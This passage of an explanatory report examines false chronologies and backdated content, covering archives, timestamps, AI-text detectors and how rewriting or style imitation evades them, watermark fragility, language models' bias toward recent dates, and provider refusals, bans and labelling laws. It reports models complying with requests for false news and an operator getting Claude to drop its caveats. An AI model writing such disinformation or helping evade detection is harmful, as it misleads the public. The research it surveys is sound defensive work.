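| 2 May | 410 | The crack in the dam |
| 12 May | 431 | "The dam will burst within a week" |
| 14 May | 417 | A school concert |
| 17 May | 423 | The summer fair |

Post 431 appears to be the second of the four, but it has the highest number, so the blogger created it last. If the date on post 423 is right, the blogger created the prediction no earlier than 17 May, the day after the burst.

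Scheduled posts can produce the same pattern without any forgery. If the blogger wrote the posts about the concert and the fair by 12 May and set them to appear later, the prediction could be genuine. The method can also miss a forgery, because an old post keeps its low number when the blogger replaces its text.

Heppell and colleagues found that 39.4% of the Arabic versions were backdated, as were 7% to 12% of the versions in each of the other five foreign languages. Together, these shares imply about 1,320 backdated translations, or one in eight. Of the English articles, 0.2% were backdated, by two days at most, and the researchers attributed this to scheduling. Most of the false dates were off by days or weeks, but the Spanish and Chinese translations of one English article appeared 136 days after the date they carried.

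The researchers suspect that the operators had limited resources and translated an article only when a campaign needed it in that language, then gave the translation the original's date to make it look timely. Nobody has the operators' own account, but the explanation fits the near absence of backdating in English. The false dates might lead someone studying the campaign to conclude that Spanish and Chinese readers received that article four and a half months before they did. Unlike the wrong date on the Charlie Kirk book, these dates didn't make the articles look like predictions.

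### Archives, timestamps and signed records

Post numbers are useful only on sites that show them. A web archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, can provide evidence about almost any public page because it stores copies with their capture times. A copy of the blogger's prediction captured on 13 May would prove that it existed before the burst. An earliest copy from 21 May would prove little, since the archive may not have captured the page sooner. A copy of the blog's full list of posts from 15 May, without the prediction, would be much stronger evidence of backdating.

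Epoch AI, a research group, tested AI detectors using passages by bloggers and fiction writers. It took the passages from web pages that the Wayback Machine had archived before 2022, so they had to be older than ChatGPT.

Search engines' date filters do not reliably exclude later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 forecasting questions with known answers and used Google's date filter to look for pages from before each question opened. About a third of the 38,879 pages they found contained information from after that date. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figure was 55%. These figures are approximate because a language model judged the pages, and it matched human annotators on 76% of a sample.

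Much of the later information came from updates to old pages and from sidebars with links to new stories. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so some of its content must have been added after the marked date. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using stored copies with a known capture time, though they didn't test this. Researchers use similar date limits when they test fact-checking programs, so those tests may have included evidence that didn't exist when the claim was made.

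Writers can also create evidence of a text's date in advance with a trusted timestamp. A program reduces the text to a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even a comma. A timestamping service adds the current time to the hash and signs the two together with a secret key. Anyone with the text can later recompute the hash and check the signature. If both checks succeed, and the service is honest and has kept its key safe, this proves that the text existed in that exact form by that time.

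A timestamp doesn't prove that a text is true, since the service will sign the hash of a false timeline as well as an accurate one. It also doesn't show when the text was first written. The International Burke Institute dated the article on migration January 2026, although it had come out the previous April, and the institute could have obtained a genuine timestamp for it in January. A timestamp can also support a dishonest prediction. The blogger could timestamp one post predicting that the dam would burst and another predicting that it would hold, then publish only the one that turned out to be right.

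The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed provenance records. A camera, editing program or AI tool adds a record to a file describing how and when it made or changed the content, then signs the record together with a hash of the content. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key vouched for the record and that the signed content hasn't changed since. The record can still be wrong, for example if the camera's clock was set incorrectly.

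These records are less useful for text than for photographs and video, because copying the words to a new page doesn't copy the record. Much genuine content has no record, so a missing one isn't evidence of forgery. The records could still help against impersonation. Icard and colleagues note that the CopyCop campaign has posed as *Le Monde* and *Ouest-France*. If those newspapers signed all their articles, readers could check whether a suspicious article and its date came from them.

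### How often AI detectors are wrong

None of these records shows whether AI wrote a text unless the writer or the tool disclosed it. Detectors estimate this from the wording. Some use a language model to measure how predictable each word is, because AI text tends to be more predictable than human text. Others are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing. Both kinds produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human writing.

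Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on several kinds of text, including 300 news articles from before 2020 and versions of those articles written by four AI models. The table gives the results for news, and its last column shows the range across the models.

| Detector | Human news wrongly flagged | AI news missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% | 0–0.3% |
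| Originality.ai | 0.3% | 0–1.0% |
| GPTZero | 1.0% | 0–1.7% |
| RoBERTa (free, trained on text from GPT-2) | 78% | 6–14% |

The three commercial products did very well, but the researchers had tuned each threshold to the texts they scored. With one fixed threshold for every kind of writing, Originality.ai missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4.

News organisations can test AI detectors for false alarms on their own archives. *Echoes of Automation*, a 2025 study of AI in newsmaking, ran detectors on about 17,000 *Washington Post* articles from 2012 to 2017, which are old enough that any flag was almost certainly a mistake. The study then counted a newer article as AI-written only if at least two of three detectors flagged it.

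Short texts are harder to classify because they contain less evidence. Jabarian and Imas gave each of four models only about nine news items of fewer than 50 words to imitate. Of the 36 AI versions, GPTZero missed 8 and Pangram missed 3. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that the detector RADAR flagged 61% of 50-word human texts as AI, at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, kept its false alarms at 1% but caught only 32% of the AI texts, compared with 72% of longer ones.

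Some detectors do not accept short texts. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) gives minimums of 80 words for QuillBot and 250 characters for GPTZero. A false chronology can be shorter than both minimums, as in the ten-word sentence "The council approved the money only after the dam burst."

Rewriting is another way to avoid detection. When Jabarian and Imas ran AI texts through StealthGPT, a commercial tool for disguising them, GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer texts. *Attacking Only Half the Data* reports that replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms worked well against detectors that measure predictability, because the replacements were less predictable, but had almost no effect on trained classifiers.

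A forger may be able to evade AI detectors without a separate tool, by having the model imitate a particular author. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models wrote from a simple prompt, no detector missed more than 1% of the passages. When the models first read five passages by a particular author and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18%. The test covered blogs, fiction and scientific writing but not news, and the miss rate varied so much between these genres that it is hard to guess what it would be for a newspaper's style.

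### Watermarks

A watermark avoids some of this guesswork by adding a hidden pattern to the text as the model generates it. Google's SynthID for text is the best-known example, and *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) describes its method as a kind of tournament. The model generates several candidates for the next word, a secret key is used to give each one a random-looking score, and candidates with higher scores tend to win. The text reads normally, but someone with the key can recompute the scores and check whether their average is higher than chance would produce.

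In a simplified watermarking scheme, each word scores 0 or 1, and ordinary text averages 0.5 while watermarked text averages 0.6. Chance typically moves the average by about 0.035 in a 200-word text, so 0.6 stands out, but it moves the average by about 0.11 in a 20-word text, so ordinary text could easily average 0.6. Paraphrasing replaces the watermarked words with words that score at random, which pulls the average back towards 0.5.

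*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that the detector confirmed the watermark in only 20% of unaltered SynthID texts and gave an uncertain result for the rest. Of 59 texts in which it had found the mark, 58 lost it after paraphrasing. It also found a mark in 10 of 184 human texts that the researchers had paraphrased but not watermarked. Detection held up better in a 2025 test cited in the same paper, falling to 50% after paraphrasing and 23% after translation. The results evidently depend on the set-up, but none of them would justify an accusation based on a watermark alone.

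The bigger problem for catching propagandists is that whoever runs the model has to add the watermark. CopyCop's operators, who apparently run their own models, have no reason to add one. Laws that require AI content to be labeled also depend on operators complying.

### Authorship and accuracy

Even a perfect detector of AI writing wouldn't show whether a timeline is true. Lu and colleagues' AI system dated events slightly better than people did, and Trump put the Schiff hearing at the wrong point in the sequence of events without using AI.

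AI-written news is also too common for a detector's flag to be much evidence of a false chronology. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that the detector Pangram labelled 9.1% of recent articles as wholly or partly AI-generated. Only seven of the 200 flagged articles that the researchers read disclosed the use of AI. Readers may well object to the lack of disclosure, but it isn't evidence that the articles got their dates wrong.

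An AI detector may give the same label to a story that a journalist only polished with AI and to one that AI invented entirely. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human-written academic abstracts that a model had edited, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. These flags were correct that AI had been involved, but the facts could still have come entirely from the human author.

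Whether AI wrote a text matters more when the deception is about the author. For example, evidence that AI wrote an article supposedly by an expert with a doctorate is a good reason to check whether the expert exists.

### Do language models favour newer dates?

Publishers could also use false dates to influence chatbots that search the web. These chatbots select a few pages from many. If they prefer recent ones, a publisher could get an old page into more answers by changing only its date.

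In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models, none newer than 2024, rank 100 passages by their relevance to a query. They then added invented publication dates, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one, and had each model rank its list again. The passages in the new top ten were dated 0.8 to 4.8 years later on average than those in the original top ten, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places.

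Some of this shift may not come from a preference for new dates. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so replacing any of its items would have made it newer. The researchers didn't repeat the ranking without dates to see how much the order changed anyway.

In a second test, models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. Fang and colleagues then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other one 2025. Llama 3 8B reversed the most choices (25%), and Qwen2.5 72B reversed the fewest (9%). These figures may also be too high, because adding any date at all may change some choices. The researchers never gave the preferred passage the newer date, which would have shown how often that happens.

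*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a better-controlled experiment. The researchers gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with its true revision date, and asked about a day when the newer version was current. In one pair, the older version had the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with Columbus and the newer had him with Boston. The researchers also gave each version an invented collection date, supposedly the day someone had downloaded it. One collection date matched the day in the question and the other was a day later.

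Swapping these two dates, so that the older version had the matching one, cut the share of correct answers by 38 to 51 percentage points in five models with downloadable weights. In most of those cases, the models gave the outdated answer instead. Telling them not to choose by collection date barely helped. The models favored the older version even though its collection date was the earlier of the two, so they weren't simply picking the newest date. To exploit this, a deceiver would choose a date that people were likely to ask about.

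The swap misled GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 much less, lowering their accuracy by at most 2.3 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. But the true revision dates were always visible in this experiment. A forger would falsify the publication date itself, and a model that reads dates carefully could still rely on a false one.

Chatbots tend to cite newer pages than Google returns. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the median age of sources for questions about consumer electronics was 62 to 90 days for three AI services and 130 days for Google. For questions about cars, it was 148 to 217 days for the AI services and 493 days for Google, although the researchers could find a date for fewer than half of Google's pages. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports a similar lean towards recent pages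 for time-sensitive questions, where users would want them.

These services might cite newer pages because they use different websites, not because of the pages' dates. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) accounted for this by comparing pages from the same website over 90 days of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Older pages got about 5% fewer citations for each standard deviation of age, but the link didn't pass all the researchers' checks. How closely a page's title or best paragraph matched users' questions made about three times as much difference. The questions were about home internet services, so age may matter more when people ask about the news. None of these studies tested whether changing the date on a live page makes chatbots cite it more often.

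## Refusals, account bans, labels and laws

A company that runs a language model can train it to refuse requests for false news, and can ban people who keep asking. Once a false timeline is public, the law may require a label on it, and a fact-checker may publish a correction. Nobody designed these safeguards specifically for misleading chronologies, and nearly all the evidence about them comes from claims that are false regardless of the order of events.

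### Company rules and refusals

During elections, people may not use Claude to run deceptive political campaigns, create fake content to influence political discourse or spread misleading information about voting, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). These rules concern the purpose of a text more than the kind of falsehood in it, so they should cover an account of a candidate's career that puts events in the wrong order as well as an invented quotation. OpenAI published a similar statement before the American midterms, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026).

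Anthropic tested its models on 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Sonnet 4.6 to all but about one (99.8%). In longer simulated conversations that copied the tactics of influence operations, Opus scored 94% and Sonnet 90%. Anthropic designed and graded these tests itself.

Outside researchers have found much more compliance, though mostly in older models. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) turned claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had found false into 440 plain requests for an article. Llama 3.3 wrote 68% of the articles requested in English about the United States, and GPT-4o wrote 77% of those about Cameroon.

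The researchers then put other countries' names into the same requests. Llama complied about 66% of the time for the United States and Britain, but 82% for Yemen and 83% for Eswatini. Khan and colleagues attribute such gaps to weaker safeguards for countries that training data cover less well. Plausibility may explain part of the difference, because a report of two cases of Marburg virus is easier to believe about some countries than others. Compliance also varied with the language of the request.

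*DeflectBench* (2026) tested whether newer models would write fallacious arguments, for instance to deflect attention from a claim. GPT-5.5 refused about half the time, while Grok 4.3 almost never refused. Claude and GPT-5.5 tended to refuse the same requests, but the overlap had more to do with how a request was framed than with the claim it concerned. This suggests that models may fail to refuse requests for false chronologies, which they can recognise only from the content.

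The best-known audits, by the rating company NewsGuard, use neutral questions, prompts that assume a false claim is true, and prompts that imitate a person trying to get round the safeguards. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of their answers in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as NewsGuard reports in an extract in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025).

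About half of that rise may come from the chatbots answering every prompt. In 2024 they answered only 69% of the prompts. If they had answered the rest equally badly, that year's rate would have been 26% instead of 18%, and worse answers would account for only nine of the 17 points. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate for January 2026 at just over 28%, based on 11 chatbots and only ten false claims.

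### Requests that look harmless

A request to arrange a list of true events contains nothing violent, defamatory or obviously invented. If the resulting timeline is false, the error is in a date or in a word such as "after", and a model can detect it only if it has information about the true order. It usually won't have that information for recent town council business.

Khan and colleagues tested filters that read a request before the model does. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6% of their English requests as unsafe, up from 4.2% and 6.1% for the two previous versions, mainly because Meta had added a category for defamation. A request for an article about how full-time jobs were falling throughout Joe Biden's presidency fits none of the categories well, since it makes a false claim about time but defames nobody. The same would be true of a request for an article that gives the wrong date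 for a vote.

They also tried making the system look for evidence first. A search program found up to five documents about the claim, and the model wrote the article only if they supported it. This cut the number of false articles by up to 53%, but it also blocked many true ones because the search often failed to find clear confirmation. The check might still pass a false chronology made of real events unless the provider also verified their order, which would require finding a dated source for every event in every request.

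Khan and colleagues also ask whether language models should write news at all. They suggest that a model should write a news article only when it can verify the facts in reliable sources and cite them, with an exception for verified journalists. Reporters need the exception because a scoop has no published source to cite. But somebody would have to decide who counts as a journalist, and a freelancer or the editor of a village newsletter might well not qualify.

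Other people have good reasons to ask for a chronology that contradicts the published record. A historian may think the standard date of a battle is wrong. A novelist may want the dam to burst before the council votes. Wang and colleagues needed thousands of false articles to train and test their detector, and a model that refused all such requests would have refused theirs.

Strict refusal would mostly affect people like these, because deceivers are presumably a small minority of those who ask for timelines. If one request in 1,000 were deceptive, a filter that blocked 90% of deceptive requests and 2% of honest ones would block about 22 honest requests for every deceptive one. These numbers are only illustrative, but the filter would have to be extremely accurate for the ratio to look acceptable.

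A model can also write the timeline and flag dates that may be wrong. Similarly, in DeflectBench, about a quarter of Claude's outputs included disclaimers that undercut the argument it had been asked to make. A deceiver can remove such warnings. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user connected with Russian state media who told Claude to drop its caveats about unverified claims and present everything as confirmed. Flagging still helps honest users who have copied down a wrong date, and they may be more common than deceivers.

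### Who account bans can reach

A company that runs a language model can see an influence operation while the operators are still planning and writing, whereas a social media company usually sees it once the posts are circulating. Anthropic says that seeing operations early often lets it act before they find an audience, but that it loses sight of them once the material is published.

Anthropic banned 29 accounts used by one person in Bangladesh to fabricate Bengali news. The operator wrote a program that asked Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines and three full stories. It produced at least 300 stories supporting the Awami League, which has been out of power since 2024. "No one knows the news is fake," the operator wrote. Anthropic expects the operator to try again with new accounts and has built tools to detect the same pattern of behaviour.

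The ban could not undo what Claude had already written. A second program scheduled the finished videos on YouTube a month or more ahead, so they could have kept appearing after the accounts were banned unless YouTube stopped them. Anthropic did share its findings with the platforms. The scheduling is also slightly deceptive about timing, because viewers would take a story written weeks earlier for that day's news.

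In another case, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 imitation news sites. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation early, and most of the articles attracted little visible attention. Even so, the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and banning an account doesn't take them offline.

A simulation suggests why leftover articles might matter. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues had some AI agents promote invented claims to others through messages and articles on a simulated web. When those agents stopped posting, the other agents' acceptance of the claims barely declined, because they could still find the articles and had kept their own notes. People may forget the claims or lose interest, but chatbots that search the web could keep finding an abandoned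 site for years.

Providers are best at catching repetition. Anthropic first noticed signs of coordination in the French network when its sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. A single false timeline about one council doesn't show that kind of repetition. Anthropic also relied partly on outsiders, and found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner mercenary group.

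Bans don't stop people from running models on their own computers, because there is no account to close. The developer also has no record of the requests, and whoever runs the model can undo its training to refuse. CopyCop's operators apparently work this way. Many small models rarely refuse even without such changes. Those tested in *Do small language models generate realistic variable-quality fake news headlines?* (2025) declined fewer than 1% of requests for fake headlines.

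Refusals and bans have the most effect on people who need the strongest commercial models, but someone can put two true events in the wrong order without one.

### Whether labels change belief

Experiments have had mixed results on whether labelling a text as AI-written makes readers believe it less. A 2026 review by the International Panel on the Information Environment, summarised in EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub*, drew on 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants and found that the effects of labels were inconsistent and depended on the label's design.

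Two experiments on AI labels found different effects. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States. Readers judged headlines less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false and whether or not AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Nearly all of them believed the label, but it did not significantly change how far their opinions moved.

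The results aren't fully comparable, since one experiment measured whether people thought a headline was accurate and the other measured whether an argument changed their minds. A false timeline makes factual claims and can also persuade. Readers may doubt a labelled account a little and still accept its suggestion that the council acted too late. And if the label lowers trust in true and false articles equally, it doesn't help readers tell a correct chronology from a wrong one.

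Labels also help only if someone adds them. Very few of the American newspaper articles that Pangram flagged as AI-generated disclosed the use of AI, and anonymous propagandists have even less reason to label their work.

### Labelling laws in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act imposes two duties that affect written news. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can read, and the law firm Sidley notes that this covers text as well as sound, images and video. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text on a matter of public interest must label it clearly, and the same applies to deepfakes. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date and offers a voluntary code on how to comply.

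That summer, the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the duty to label published text, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Generative systems already on the market before 2 August got a short extension, until 2 December, to add machine-readable marks, according to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*. Both duties were therefore in force by 5 December 2026, but the marking duty was too recent for anyone to know how well companies were complying.

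The duty to label text has a large exception, mentioned in Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’* (2026), for news that a person has reviewed or an editor controls. For the exception to apply, the Act also requires a person or organisation to take editorial responsibility for the publication. A newspaper could have AI write its timeline of the dam disaster, edit the result, miss a wrong date and legally publish it without a label. The exception is reasonable because the paper is answerable for the mistake, as it would be for a reporter's.

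China's labelling measures and California's AI Transparency Act divide things up differently.

| Law | Starting date | Does it cover text? | Exception for edited news |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 (2 December for marks from older systems) | Yes | Yes, from the visible label |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Yes, with visible labels and hidden metadata | None |
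| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, as amended in 2025 | No, only images, video and audio | Not needed |

The Chinese measures also require people who post AI-generated content to declare it, and platforms to check for the hidden marks. A provider may supply content without a visible label if the user asks and takes responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must keep a record for at least six months. This record could help an investigator find out who produced a false timeline and when.

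California's law applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. It requires generated images, video and audio to carry a hidden record that includes the time and date at which the system made or altered the file. That record would be useful evidence against backdating, but the law does not cover text, where most false chronologies appear.

None of these laws requires an article's dates to be right. They deal with who or what produced the content. In Europe, an AI-written timeline that nobody has reviewed needs a label even if it is accurate, while a false timeline written by a person doesn't.

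### Warnings in advance

Some researchers try to prepare readers before they meet a falsehood, which they call "prebunking". *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written warnings about election rumours, presented as either an article or a chatbot conversation. The same researchers had earlier reported a trial with 4,293 registered American voters, in which AI-assisted warnings reduced belief in specific rumours for at least a week.

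This method suits elections because the same rumours come back each time. Nobody can warn people about a false timeline of the dam disaster before the dam has burst, so any earlier warning has to be general. The panel whose review EU DisinfoLab summarises proposes short explanations of how AI works, for people to read before they see misleading content. Readers could also learn to look for the dates in any story that implies blame, which is sensible advice that none of these trials tested.

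In the simulation by Yu and colleagues, corrections that refuted a particular claim worked better than general precautions given at the start. The most effective measure reduced acceptance of the false claims from 84.4% to 27.8%. The subjects were AI agents, so the result applies more directly to chatbots that read false articles than to people who do.

Readers can also ask a chatbot whether a story is true. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true. Six chatbots with web access debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time. They left the falsehoods unchallenged less often than a first page of search results did.

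Some answers were hard to classify. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never published it, and added a caution only in the sixth paragraph. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that chatbots are wrong more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. Those conditions would fit a local scandal better than a famous war. NPR judged only whether the answers dealt with the central claim, so a chatbot could have passed with a wrong date in its answer.

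Relying on chatbots may make people worse at judging news on their own. In a month-long study at the MIT Media Lab, which EU DisinfoLab also summarises, talking to a chatbot immediately made people 21% more accurate at judging news. By the fourth week, their accuracy without the chatbot had fallen 15.3% below where it started.

### Corrections that give the true order

A correction to a false chronology can give the right sequence as well as say that the published one is false, and an old experiment suggests that this might help. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said the closet had actually been empty. Many readers still used the materials to explain the fire, but they did so less if they also learned of another possible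 cause, such as arson.

The readers apparently needed a replacement for the explanation they had lost. If so, telling people that the claim about the council's late vote is false may not be enough, since that leaves the burst dam unexplained. "The council approved the money on 9 May, a week before the dam burst" is better because it rules out the accusation. Adding that the repairs hadn't started by the 16th, if that was the case, would also explain why the vote didn't save the town.

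FactCheck.org's correction of Trump's story about Schiff gave the dates of both events, but nobody measured its effect on readers' beliefs. The warehouse experiment changed the supposed cause of a fire but not the order of events. To test whether giving the true sequence helps, researchers could show all participants the same false article about the dam, then one of three corrections: a bare statement that the article is wrong, the correct dates, or the correct dates with an explanation of why the repairs came too late. A week later, they would ask participants who was to blame and in what order things had happened.
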